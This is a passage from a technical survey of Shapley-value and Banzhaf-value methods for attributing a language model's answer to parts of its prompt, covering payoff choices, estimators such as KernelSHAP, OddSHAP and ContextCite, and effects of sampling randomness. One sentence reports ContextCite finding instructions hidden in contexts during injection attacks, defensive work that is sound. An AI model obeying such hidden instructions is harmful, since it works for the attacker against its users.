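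For a question about a wireless controller's quality, a review that contrasted the controller with a bad one from eBay got the highest value, 1.83. A review that mostly mentioned fast shipping and a grandson's Christmas got 0.17. The eight values sum to 9.0. A negative value would mean that a review made the summary worse. Ye and Yoganarasimhan say this is rare and suggest removing reviews with negative values from the set retrieved for that question.

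They also tested two simple rules for dividing the credit. An equal split among the eight reviews had an average error of 158% relative to the Shapley values, and a split by each review's relevance to the question had an error of 32%. The absolute errors were almost the same, at 0.33 and 0.34 points, compared with an average Shapley value of 1.08. The percentages differ because an equal split gives too much credit to reviews with values near zero, where a small absolute error is a large percentage. Computing Shapley values for groups of similar reviews, and dividing each group's value equally among its members, reduced the error to 12% with 60% of the computation needed for the full calculation.

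The results do not depend much on which model does the grading. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the Shapley values correlated at 0.915 with the original ones. Both models are now old, and two models can share the same biases, so a comparison with human readers would be more convincing. Ye and Yoganarasimhan leave that comparison to future work.

A more basic limitation is that the judge reads only the summary and has no independent knowledge of the product, so a detailed fake review could receive more credit than an honest but vague one.

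### From whole answers to key points

Averaging several grades helps when the judge grades the same text differently each time, but not when it consistently gives different grades to two texts with the same meaning. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) give an example in *MaxShapley*. A model wrote two answers about the author Connie May Fowler, which both called her a memoirist and cited the same two memoirs. They differed mainly in small points of wording, such as "was definitely a memoirist" in the first and "was a memoirist" in the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave the first answer 0.3 and the second 1.0 in each of ten runs.

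The model wrote the answer that scored 0.3 from four relevant sources, and the other answer from the same kind of material plus an irrelevant source. If these scores are the payoffs of two coalitions, the irrelevant source has a marginal contribution of 0.7 for a change in phrasing. Shapley values use many such differences, and each involves regenerated answers that may vary in ways that don't matter to a reader.

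Patel and colleagues' MaxShapley method leaves the displayed answer unchanged. A language model first splits the answer into key points. For example, for a question about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, the key points are that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. The model then scores how well each source supports each key point, from 0 (no support) to 1 (complete support).

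If s_ij is the support of source i for key point j, and w_j is the weight of that key point, the payoff is

$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{ij}$$

Only the best supporting source in the coalition thus counts toward each key point. In the experiments, all key points of an answer had equal weight. Suppose three sources have these invented scores for the question about Shirley Temple.

| Source | Support for the film role | Support for the government post | Shapley value |
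|---|---|---|---|
| Film article | 1.0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Biography | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.600 |
| Fan page | 0 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

For the film role, the article and the biography can each supply the first 0.7 of support. Whichever joins first adds it, and each is equally likely to be first, so they get 0.35 each. Only the article supplies the last 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.65. For the government post, the biography and the fan page split the first 0.3 equally, and only the biography supplies the remaining 0.7, so their values are 0.85 and 0.15. By additivity, each source's final Shapley value is the average of its values for the two key points.

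In general, one sorts the m sources by their support for a key point, so that s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s_m, and sets s₀ = 0. The source in position r then receives

$$\phi_r = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}}{m - \ell + 1}$$

for that key point. The formula gives exact Shapley values for this payoff, and no further model calls are needed once the support scores exist. Their number grows in proportion to the number of sources, whereas the number of coalitions doubles with each new source.

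### How well MaxShapley works

Patel and colleagues tested the method on about 100 questions from each of three collections (HotPotQA, MuSiQUE and MS MARCO), with six sources per question. Two people had labelled which sources were relevant. For a question with K relevant sources, the score compares those sources with the K sources that had the highest values. It is the number of sources in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

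With GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88 on MuSiQUE and used 5.4% of the tokens needed to regenerate and judge an answer for every coalition. KernelSHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement. On two of the collections, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than the exact Shapley values of the judged answers did. One was HotPotQA, even though the judge for the exact values had a correct reference answer there.

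The savings are clear, but agreement with human labels is a somewhat easy test, because people marked whether a source was relevant, which is close to what the support scores measure directly. The rankings also correlated fairly strongly with those from judged answers on HotPotQA and MuSiQUE (above 0.5) and moderately on MS MARCO, but Patel and colleagues point out that neither human labels nor judged answers are a perfect standard.

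The results depend on how the model splits the answer into key points. If it splits one fact into two and leaves another whole, the sources for the split fact get more weight. In a smaller test, omitting a step that filters out redundant key points raised agreement on MuSiQUE from 0.76 to 0.89 but lowered it on MS MARCO from 0.78 to 0.73.

MaxShapley also never changes the prompt of the model that wrote the answer, so it can't measure whether that model used a source. An article gets credit for supporting a fact in the answer even if the model could have stated that fact without the article. Support may be what a reader wants from citations, but it is a weaker basis for claims about how the model arrived at its answer.

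Paying sources according to their Shapley values can also make copying profitable. Suppose two publishers each have a source that fully supports the only key point, so each receives half the credit. If one of them adds an identical page, each of the three sources receives a third, and that publisher's share rises to two thirds. The publisher gains even though each copy earns less, which is the reason Ye and Yoganarasimhan give for arguing that Shapley values discourage duplicates. Patel and colleagues describe a variant that pays extra when several sources confirm the same point, and warn that it would need safeguards against copies and minor rewrites.

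### Explaining an answer and valuing it

A source can fully support a false answer. Suppose a user asks where Maria was born. The prompt contains her birth certificate, which says Lyon, and a fan site, which says Oslo. The model answers "Oslo", but the correct answer is "Lyon". The probabilities below are invented.

| Players present | Probability of "Oslo" | Probability of "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
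| Neither | 1% | 1% |
| Birth certificate | 1% | 90% |
| Fan site | 90% | 1% |
| Both | 60% | 38% |

To explain the answer, we use the log probability of "Oslo", the text that the model gave. To find out what helped the model to be right, we use the log probability of "Lyon". A third option is a task score, which is 1 if the most likely answer is correct and 0 otherwise. (With neither source, assume that the most likely answer is some other city.)

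| Player | Shapley value for "Oslo" | Shapley value for "Lyon" | Shapley value for the task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth certificate | −0.20 | 4.07 | 0.5 |
| Fan site | 4.30 | −0.43 | −0.5 |

The fan site led the model to this answer instead of the correct one, so its value is positive in the first column and negative in the others. A developer tracing the source of the mistake needs the first column. Someone deciding which sources to keep needs one of the others, because ranking sources by their influence on this answer would put the misleading fan site first.

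*TracLLM* (2025) uses a payoff of 1 if the model still gives the observed output and 0 otherwise, which suits tracing mistakes. It proves that, under certain assumptions, text that induces the output receives a positive Shapley value, whether the text is true or false. MaxShapley would give the fan site all the credit here too, because the key point comes from the displayed answer.

The log-probability payoffs for explaining the model's answer and for valuing it are identical when the answer matches the reference word for word, but they differ when the model is wrong. A set of questions that a model nearly always gets right therefore reveals little about the difference.

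The Shapley values for the task score sum to zero in this example, because the model is wrong both with and without the two sources. The birth certificate's help and the fan site's harm cancel, so each source's share of the total is undefined. The log probability of "Lyon" still increases, because the sources together make the correct answer 38 times as likely. Finer task scores can avoid some cases where the score is the same with and without the sources. In code completion, *RepoShapley* (2026) uses similarity to the known solution as well as exact match.

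Payoffs based on correctness predate chatbots. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes methods that divide a model's average error among its input features to show how much each feature contributes to accuracy. Watson and colleagues point out that, in practice, someone has to know the true answers. This kind of payoff is therefore unavailable when a user asks a question that nobody has answered yet.

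### Scores over many tasks

Some tasks come with an automatic check, such as a program's tests or the known result of a calculation. The payoff can then be a success rate over many tasks, and the Shapley values measure how much each part of the prompt contributes in general. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to skills, which are documents of rules, examples and scripts that an AI agent uses to do a particular kind of work. The players are the parts of the document, and v(S) is the agent's average score on a fixed set of tasks when it has only the parts in S.

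On a mathematics benchmark, the agent scored 48.3% without the skill and 65.0% with the full skill document. The description that triggers the skill made no difference by itself, so the 16.7-point gain is divided among the other parts of the document. Because Shapley values are additive, a part's value is the average of its values on the individual tasks. A rule that helps the agent on one task and hurts it on another can therefore have a value of zero.

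Li and colleagues also separate the effect of a part's content from the effect of its length. They compute the values once with missing parts deleted and once with missing parts replaced by neutral filler of the same length. The value with filler measures the effect of the content alone. Deletion also shortens the prompt, so the value with deletion measures the net effect of keeping the part. If a long example is worth 4 points with filler and 1 point with deletion, its length lowers its value by 3 points, so it makes sense to shorten it.

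They allow only coalitions that still form a usable document, so a rule that refers to a script never appears without the script. This avoids measuring how the agent handles broken instructions, but the values are no longer ordinary Shapley values, because some orders in which the parts could join are excluded. The method also takes far more computation than attributing a single answer. With 50 parts, 40 tasks and only ten orders, computing both sets of values in full would take 40,800 runs of the agent.

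## Estimating the values with a limited number of model calls

Computing exact Shapley values for n players takes 2ⁿ model calls, which is about a million for twenty players and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Analysts therefore have to estimate the values from a sample of coalitions, unless the game is small or the payoff has a structure that simplifies the calculation, as MaxShapley's does. The payoff function affects both how much compute each call takes and how many calls a good estimate requires.

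### The cost of one payoff

With a 2,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, the log-probability payoff requires one pass over all 2,200 tokens. The similarity payoff requires one pass over the prompt and then about 200 more passes to generate the answer, one for each token. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) estimates roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the total arithmetic is nearly the same. But hardware can process known tokens in parallel, so scoring an answer usually takes much less time than generating one.

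AttriBoT estimates leave-one-out effects on the log probability of a fixed answer. With all its shortcuts, it is over 300 times as fast as the plain calculation and takes a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. If both figures apply to the same setting, the plain calculation takes about as long as generating ten answers, even though it scores the answer once for every source in the prompt.

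One shortcut is to cache the model's intermediate results for the opening text that two prompts share, so that the software computes them only once. This theoretically halves the work for leave-one-out effects, and AttriBoT ran 1.6 times as fast in practice. A similar saving is possible when players join one at a time, because each prompt matches the previous one up to the place where the new player appears.

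It is hard to keep computation this low when the payoff requires a new answer for each coalition. With 20 documents as players, 100 sampled orders take about 1,900 calls. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, one explanation takes 9.5 million generated tokens. Using a judge to score the answers adds more calls. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's graded summaries cost about half a cent per coalition, so 1,900 coalitions would cost about $10.

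### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value. The analyst draws a random order of the players and adds them to the reference one by one, computing the payoff after each addition. After m orders, the estimate for each player is the average of its m marginal contributions. Each order takes n − 1 new calls, since the reference and the complete prompt are the same in every order.

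The estimate is correct on average, and the players' estimates sum to v(N) − v(∅) even after a single order. If s_i is the standard deviation of player i's contributions across orders, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In Mohammadi's flight question, the price "$350" had a Shapley value of −0.03 with a standard error of 0.02 after 1,000 orders. This implies that its individual contributions had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, about twenty times the size of the value itself.

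The choice of payoff changes s_i. In the earlier example with a hint, a key and a coded word, the hint's Shapley value was 3.74 with the log probability, and its contributions have a standard deviation of 2.95 across orders. With the plain probability, the value was 0.105 and the standard deviation is 0.178. The standard deviation is therefore 79% of the value with the log probability and 169% with the plain probability, so the plain probability needs about 4.6 times as many orders for the same relative accuracy. This is because the hint makes a large difference to the probability only when it is added to the coded word alone, which happens in one order out of six.

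Following each random order with its reverse improves the estimates with little extra computation. If two players achieve something only in combination, whichever joins second gets all the credit. In the reverse order the other player gets it, so averaging the two orders gives each player the correct half. When no effect involves more than two players, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values.

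### Weighted regression

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP takes a different route. It fits an additive model, in which each player i adds a fixed amount β_i whenever it is present, by minimising

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w_{|S|}\Bigl[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad w_s = \frac{1}{s\,(n-s)\binom{n}{s}}$$

under the condition that the β_i sum to v(N) − v(∅). The weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly complete. If the sum runs over all coalitions, the fitted β_i are exactly the Shapley values, a result that Fumagalli and colleagues trace to a 1988 paper by Charnes and others.

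This holds even if the additive model fits badly. With three players, all six coalitions in the sum have the same weight. For the hint, key and coded word, with plain probability as the payoff, the best fit has coefficients of 0.105, 0.300 and 0.545, which match the Shapley values computed earlier. But the fitted model predicts that the key alone raises the probability by 0.30, when it actually has no effect. Such errors don't affect the coefficients if the regression uses all the coalitions, but they add noise if it uses only a sample.

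Each payoff helps to estimate every player's value, whereas a payoff from a sampled order helps to estimate only the values of the player that has just joined and the one that joins next. Fumagalli and colleagues compared the errors on games whose exact values they could compute, using about 100 calls per player. The table gives mean squared errors as a percentage of the error from sampled orders. LeverageSHAP refines KernelSHAP by drawing every coalition size equally often.

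| Game | Players | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review excerpt | 14 | 12% | 7% |
| Image classification | 16 | 29% | 11% |
| Health survey data | 79 | 18% | 1.7% |
| Crime statistics | 101 | 28% | 5% |

The squared error from sampling orders is inversely proportional to the number of model calls, so this method would need about eight times as many calls to match LeverageSHAP on the film review.

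### OddSHAP and its successor

OddSHAP, the method in the last column, goes further by ignoring the part of the payoff function that cannot affect the Shapley values. Any payoff function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N\setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The even part of the payoff function has the same value for a coalition and its complement. If player i joins coalition S in one order, then in the reverse order it joins the players that originally came after it, and its contribution under the even part has the same size but the opposite sign. Every order has a reverse, so these contributions cancel and the even part adds exactly zero to every Shapley value.

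Fumagalli and colleagues use this in three steps. First, they compute the payoffs of sampled coalitions and their complements, since each such pair gives one value of the odd part. Next, they fit a set of decision trees to the payoffs and use it to find the groups of three, five or more players whose joint effects matter most. Groups of even size belong to the even part, so the method skips them. Finally, they run a weighted regression that includes these groups as well as the single players. Each group T has a term β_T(−1)^{|S∩T|}, whose sign depends on whether an even or odd number of its members are present. The Shapley values follow directly from the fitted coefficients:

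$$\hat\phi_i = -2\sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

With 10,000 calls, OddSHAP's squared error was at least six times smaller than LeverageSHAP's on all the games reported, and 62 times smaller on one with 30 players. But with fewer than ten calls per player, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the decision trees' Shapley values, which are less reliable.

Part of the explanation applies to many of these estimators. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that they behave as if they had an approximate model of the payoff and used sampling only to correct it. The leading term of their squared error is a variance divided by the number of calls. That variance depends on how much of the payoff the approximate model misses, and a model that includes joint effects misses less.

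*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) also chooses which coalitions to try. After each pair of payoffs, it picks the next pair expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Averaged over 14 games, it reached OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the calls. The calculations between calls take from under a minute to about a quarter of an hour in total, so the method saves time when a single payoff takes a tenth of a second or longer, as most payoffs from a large model do. But an analyst can't send thousands of prompts at once, because the choice of each pair depends on the previous results.

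There is little evidence for text. Both studies tested only one language game, in which the players are the 14 tokens of an excerpt and the payoff is a sentiment classifier's output. Computing every payoff in this game takes only 16,384 calls. At 100 calls per player, another method, RegressionMSR, had a lower error than OddSHAP. ShapleyOG's average rank among seven estimators was 2.9 with 256 calls and 1.7 with 8,192. Neither study tested a payoff computed from generated answers, and such a payoff can change abruptly when the model switches from one answer to another.

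All these estimators aim at Shapley values and accept any payoff that gives each coalition a fixed number.

### The Banzhaf value

It is tempting to estimate a player's credit by drawing coalitions at random and comparing the average payoff with the player to the average without it. This works, but what it estimates is a different quantity, the Banzhaf value:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

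Half of all coalitions contain player i, and each of these is a coalition S of the other players with i added. If every coalition is equally likely, the average payoff with i is therefore the mean of v(S ∪ {i}) over all S, the average without i is the mean of v(S), and b_i is the first average minus the second.

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, while the Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight. With two players, the two values are equal. With fifty, over 99% of the coalitions of the other 49 players have between 15 and 34 members, but the Shapley value gives these sizes only 40% of the total weight. The Banzhaf value therefore depends almost entirely on prompts with about half their parts missing. It is also not efficient, meaning that the players' values generally don't sum to v(N) − v(∅).

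Suppose a ten-word question makes sense, and adds 1 to the payoff, only when all ten words are present. An instruction about format always adds 0.05. The Shapley value of each word is 0.1, twice that of the instruction. The Banzhaf value of each word is 1/512, or about 0.002, because the other nine words are all present in only one of every 512 coalitions. The instruction's Banzhaf value is still 0.05, so it ranks above every word.

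### What TokenSHAP estimates

Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP uses this difference of averages, with similarity to the original answer as the payoff. Its sample always contains the n prompts that each leave out a different token, and a sampling ratio sets how many random combinations to add. Before the final normalisation, the estimates approach the Banzhaf values as the sample grows to include nearly all combinations.

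With only the leave-one-out prompts, the ranking is simply the leave-one-out ranking. Let a_j be the similarity when token j is missing, and let ā be the average of these similarities. Token i is present in all the prompts except its own, so its score is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} a_j - a_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar a - a_i)$$

The score and the leave-one-out effect v(N) − a_i both fall as a_i rises, so they rank the tokens in the same order, and a normalisation that preserves the order doesn't change this. The raw scores also sum to zero, so some tokens get negative scores even if removing any token makes the answer less similar. Such a run needs only n calls plus the one for the original answer, but it has the same weakness as leave-one-out effects when the text is redundant.

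Adding a few random combinations can also give a positive score to a token that never affects the answer. Take a ten-token prompt with one such token and ten random combinations. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 when one of the other tokens is missing and 0.3 when about half are. The average with the irrelevant token covers nine prompts missing one token and about five missing roughly half, which gives 0.69. The average without it covers one prompt missing only that token, with a similarity of 1, and about five missing roughly half, which gives 0.42. The irrelevant token's raw score is the difference, 0.27. The other tokens' scores rise by a similar amount, so the ranking may not change, but the shares become more equal unless the normalisation removes the increase.

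In a test by Horovicz and Goldshmidt, adding a few random combinations sometimes introduced noise without improving accuracy. The estimates clearly improved at sampling ratios of 0.4 and above. A ratio of 0.4 requires about 400 calls for ten tokens and about 420,000 for twenty, so in practice a long prompt will get leave-one-out scores or something close to them.

### When only a few sentences matter

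If an answer depends on only a few of the sentences in a long context, an analyst can find them with far fewer calls than there are sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, keep each sentence with probability one half, score the original answer by teacher forcing and take the logit of its probability. They repeat this for a few dozen partial prompts and fit a linear model by minimising

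$$\sum_{S}\Bigl[\operatorname{logit} p(y \mid x_S) - c - \sum_{i\in S} w_i\Bigr]^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

where c is a constant. The last term, known as the LASSO penalty, sets most of the weights w_i to zero. The remaining weights are the sentences' scores.

For the logit payoff, ContextCite's scores approximate Banzhaf values, shrunk toward zero, rather than Shapley values. ContextCite draws coalitions uniformly, so whether one sentence is present is independent of which others are. Without the penalty and with every coalition included, each weight would equal the average payoff with its sentence minus the average payoff without it, which is the Banzhaf value.

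In one example, 32 calls were enough for a context of 98 sentences, about a third of the calls that a single sampled order would need. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 calls take 32 times as long as generating the answer. That is probably too high for long answers, since scoring an answer is faster than writing it. The same calls can also be used to explain any sentence of the answer separately.

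The main test of ContextCite removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the log probability of the answer fell. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat scores from attention weights, gradients and text similarity on three collections of articles and documents. It also beat KernelSHAP, most clearly when calls were few. This is good evidence that ContextCite finds important sentences, but the test doesn't measure how close its scores are to Shapley values. In three sets of attacks that hid instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 85% to 99% of cases, although two of the sets had only about twenty cases each.

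The regression can fail when the prompt contains redundant information. If five sentences state the same fact, only one in 32 random prompts omits all five. A sample of 32 has a 36% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the fact seems not to matter. An analyst can check for a poor fit by keeping a few partial prompts out of the regression and testing how well the regression predicts their payoffs, though a handful of prompts would often miss this failure too.

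Any estimator also needs a minimum number of calls to identify the important parts reliably. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat each call as a noisy message about which parts matter. Three sentences out of 98 can be chosen in 152,096 ways, so identifying the right three takes about 17 bits of information. If each call supplies at most half a bit, no method can do this reliably with many fewer than 35 calls. In their experiments, over a range of call budgets, the best possible method succeeded while regressions like KernelSHAP's failed.

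### Joint effects in long prompts

A linear model can't represent a phrase like "never fails", whose words mean something different together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" credit for the positive sentiment. SPEX looks for joint effects among up to about 1,000 players. It writes the payoff as a sum of the same terms that OddSHAP uses, one for each group of players, and assumes that only a small number of groups matter. It designs the partial prompts with an error-correcting code to identify these groups without testing every combination.

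With 100 players, SPEX needs about 20,000 calls. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold by using the observation that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the payoffs of random coalitions and extracts the important groups from them.

For generated answers, both methods use as the payoff either the perplexity of the original text or the negative logarithm of that perplexity, which is the mean log probability per token. They return a model of the payoff instead of a single score per player, but formulas can convert this model into Shapley or Banzhaf values. With the terms defined as for OddSHAP, player i's Banzhaf value is −2β_{i}, where β_{i} is the coefficient for that player alone. The player's Shapley value also includes a share of the coefficient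 for every larger group of odd size that contains the player.

ProxySPEX predicted the payoffs of new random prompts roughly 15% to 25% better than a LASSO model. Those prompts were again about half complete, so a good score is mainly evidence that the Banzhaf estimates are accurate. The Shapley values also depend on nearly empty and nearly complete prompts, which such a test rarely includes.

The next table compares the calls needed for a prompt with 100 players.

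| Method | Calls | Result | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | Leave-one-out effects | Any |
| 100 sampled orders | About 9,900 | Shapley values | Any |
| OddSHAP | 1,000 or more | Shapley values | Any with a fixed number per coalition |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Approximate Banzhaf values | Logit of the original answer's probability |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | Joint effects, convertible to either value | Class score or log probability |
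| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 | Joint effects, convertible to either value | Class score or perplexity |

### From documents to words

Another way to save calls is to find the important documents first and look inside only those. TextGenSHAP (Enouen et al.) does this by moving from documents to sentences to words, keeping only the parts that score above a threshold at each level. Suppose a prompt has ten documents of 20 sentences, each with 20 words. Adding all 4,000 words one at a time in a single order takes about 4,000 calls. If two documents and then three sentences pass the threshold, one order at each level takes about 10 calls for the documents, 40 for the sentences and 60 for the words, plus a few more if the rest of the text is added in large blocks.

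The word scores are no longer ordinary Shapley values, because the words of a document do not join coalitions independently of one another. The search can also miss influential sentences. If one sentence in a document strongly supports the answer and another strongly opposes it, the document's value may be near zero, and the method would then discard both sentences.

On ordinary questions this may be rare. AttriBoT uses the same idea for leave-one-out effects. On one set of questions, the effect of removing a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. AttriBoT can also use a smaller model to score the large model's answer. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the effects computed with a related 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones, and those computed with a 1-billion-parameter model had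 a correlation of 0.88. This substitution suits the log-probability payoff because the text to be scored is fixed. With a similarity payoff, the small model would write its own answers, which might differ from the target for reasons unrelated to the missing text.

### Generating answers faster

Many partial prompts lead to the same few answers, so TextGenSHAP also saves computation by storing every answer it has seen. For each new prompt, it runs the model once over all the stored answers together to check whether the model, picking its most likely token at each step, would write one of them. If so, the answer is already known. Otherwise, the model generates a new answer token by token, and TextGenSHAP stores it. This technique, called speculative decoding, doesn't change any answer. It would also work for similarity payoffs, but it requires control over how the model runs, which companies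 selling access to closed models don't usually give.

Enouen and colleagues timed ordinary sampling on two T5 models using one graphics processor. With ten documents and 100 sampled orders, it took 12 to 20 hours per question. Splitting the text and reusing answers cut this to about an hour. With ten orders, the time for the larger model fell from about two hours to five minutes. T5 models are now old, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

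TextGenSHAP bases its payoff on the probabilities of all the answers it has found, rather than on log probability or similarity. It credits a player whenever adding that player makes an answer more likely, and counts decreases as zero. If a document raises the probability of "Lyon" by 0.5 in half of the orders and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, its ordinary Shapley value is zero, but TextGenSHAP gives it 0.25 for that answer. The method therefore shows which documents can make an answer more likely, but not which ones can make it less likely.

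Enouen and colleagues also computed Banzhaf versions of these scores, in which each document is present with probability 50% or 10%. They used the scores to rank documents by relevance to a question, and measured the rankings by the area under the recall curve. On one collection of questions, the original order scored 84.2, and all three versions raised this to between 88.5 and 88.7. On another, the original order scored 80.2, the Shapley version 77.3, the 50% Banzhaf version 78.2 and the 10% Banzhaf version 82.4. The second collection had relevance labels for only ten documents per question, so the ranking of the versions there is uncertain.

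## Randomness in the generated answers

Most of these estimators assume that a coalition has the same payoff every time, but the payoff can vary if it comes from a sampled answer. Suppose the target is "Maria was born in Lyon." and a partial prompt leads the model to write exactly that 60% of the time and "Maria was born in Oslo." 40% of the time. With similarity based on plain word counts, the payoff is 1 for the first answer and 0.80 for the second, with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of about 0.1.

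The payoff of one sampled answer, V(S), is thus a random variable. The obvious quantity to attribute is the expected payoff, its mean over all the answers the model might give. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) shows that the Shapley values of the expected payoff equal the average of the Shapley values from many separate sets of random draws. An analyst can therefore average either the payoffs or the attributions, and both methods approach the same numbers.

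Scoring a fixed answer by teacher forcing requires no sampling. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score, which compares the log probability of a fixed response under the complete prompt with its log probability when one prompt token could be anything. The second probability is an average over the whole vocabulary, weighted by how likely each token is in that position, so this score requires no sampling either.

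Small numerical differences remain because computers round the result of each addition. The order of the additions therefore affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other prompts the hardware is processing at the same time. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts 50 times on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1.

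The last result is less reassuring for the log-probability payoff. Fu and colleagues found that the raw scores behind the probabilities varied by similar amounts everywhere, and the log probability of an unlikely token moves almost one for one with its raw score. Partial prompts often make the target unlikely, so this variation carries over to their payoffs. The differences are still usually small compared with the marginal contributions of several units in the examples about Maria.

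### Fresh and cached answers

Naudot and colleagues compare four ways to attribute a sampled answer. The first applies the Shapley formula to every coalition and calls the model each time a coalition appears in the formula. The second caches each coalition's payoff. The third computes Shapley values inside a window that slides along the prompt, and the fourth computes leave-one-out effects. For ten players, the first method takes 10,240 model calls and the second takes 1,024. The third needs at most 64 different coalitions with a window of three players, and the fourth needs 11.

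| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cached draws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

A two-player game shows why fresh draws break efficiency. The Shapley value of player 1 includes the term +½V({1}), and that of player 2 includes −½V({1}). These terms cancel in the sum if both are computed from the same answer. With fresh draws, the first answer may score 1 and the second 0.80, which leaves an error of 0.1 in the total. More draws per coalition make such errors smaller, but as Naudot and colleagues point out, they don't restore efficiency.

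Caching makes the Shapley values sum exactly to V(N) − V(∅), but each of these two payoffs comes from one particular answer. A second run with an empty cache will produce a different total and different Shapley values. Suppose there are ten players and every payoff has an independent error with standard deviation s. The total then has a standard deviation of 1.41s around its expected value with caching, compared with 0.68s when a new answer is generated each time a payoff is needed. Caching satisfies efficiency but gives a less accurate total in this example, although it uses a tenth of the calls.

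*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which each player owns a random dataset. Each draw of the data defines an ordinary game, and repeated sampling gives every player a distribution of Shapley values, with a mean and a variance. An analyst can do the same for a prompt by repeating the cached calculation with newly generated answers. Publishing only one cached run hides this spread, and Naudot and colleagues warn that doing so may make the model look less random than it is in use.

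### Credit for a token that does nothing

The table's entries for symmetry and the null player depend on the observed payoffs. If adding a token never changed any payoff in the calculation, its value is zero. But a token that has no effect on the model's probabilities will usually get a small positive or negative value, because the answers with and without it are generated separately and differ by chance. Caching doesn't prevent this, since the two prompts are different coalitions and each has its own cached answer. Two tokens with identical true effects can get different values for the same reason.

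These errors average out over repeated runs. Repetition does not remove the error that arises when the analyst uses the stored target as the complete prompt's answer. The complete prompt then has a payoff of 1 under cosine similarity. Removing a token that has no effect leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, but two sampled answers to the same prompt may have an average similarity of only 0.85. The token's leave-one-out effect is then 0.15 on average. With n tokens, its Shapley value is 0.15/n, because it joins last in 1/n of the orderings.

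Every other player gets the same spurious 0.15/n, so the ranking doesn't change, but the shares become more equal. Sampling new answers from the complete prompt and using their average similarity to the target as v(N) fixes this.

### The sliding window

The sliding-window method takes w neighbouring players at a time and keeps all players outside the window present. It computes Shapley values within each window, then averages each player's values over the windows that contain it. Naudot and colleagues use an example with four players, a window of two, and a payoff with no randomness to show that this method violates two axioms. The coalitions {a, b} and {b, c} have a payoff of 1, all four players together have 2, and every other coalition has 0.

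In the first window, c and d are present from the start. Adding the first of a and b leaves the payoff at 0, and adding the second raises it to 2, so each gets (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The same happens with b and c in the second window. In the third, a and b are already present, with a payoff of 1. Adding the first of c and d lowers it to 0, and adding the second raises it to 2, so each gets (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5.

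| Player | Shapley value | Sliding window | Printed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| d | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 3.25 | 1.25 |

Naudot and colleagues print the values obtained by removing the players outside the window, but their algorithm keeps those players. Their conclusion holds in either case. The values do not sum to 2, and a and c get different values although they are interchangeable in this game.

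A more ordinary prompt can also cause problems. If two documents are each enough to produce the answer but are too far apart to share a window, each is always added when the other is already present, so both get zero, as they do with leave-one-out.

### The symptom test

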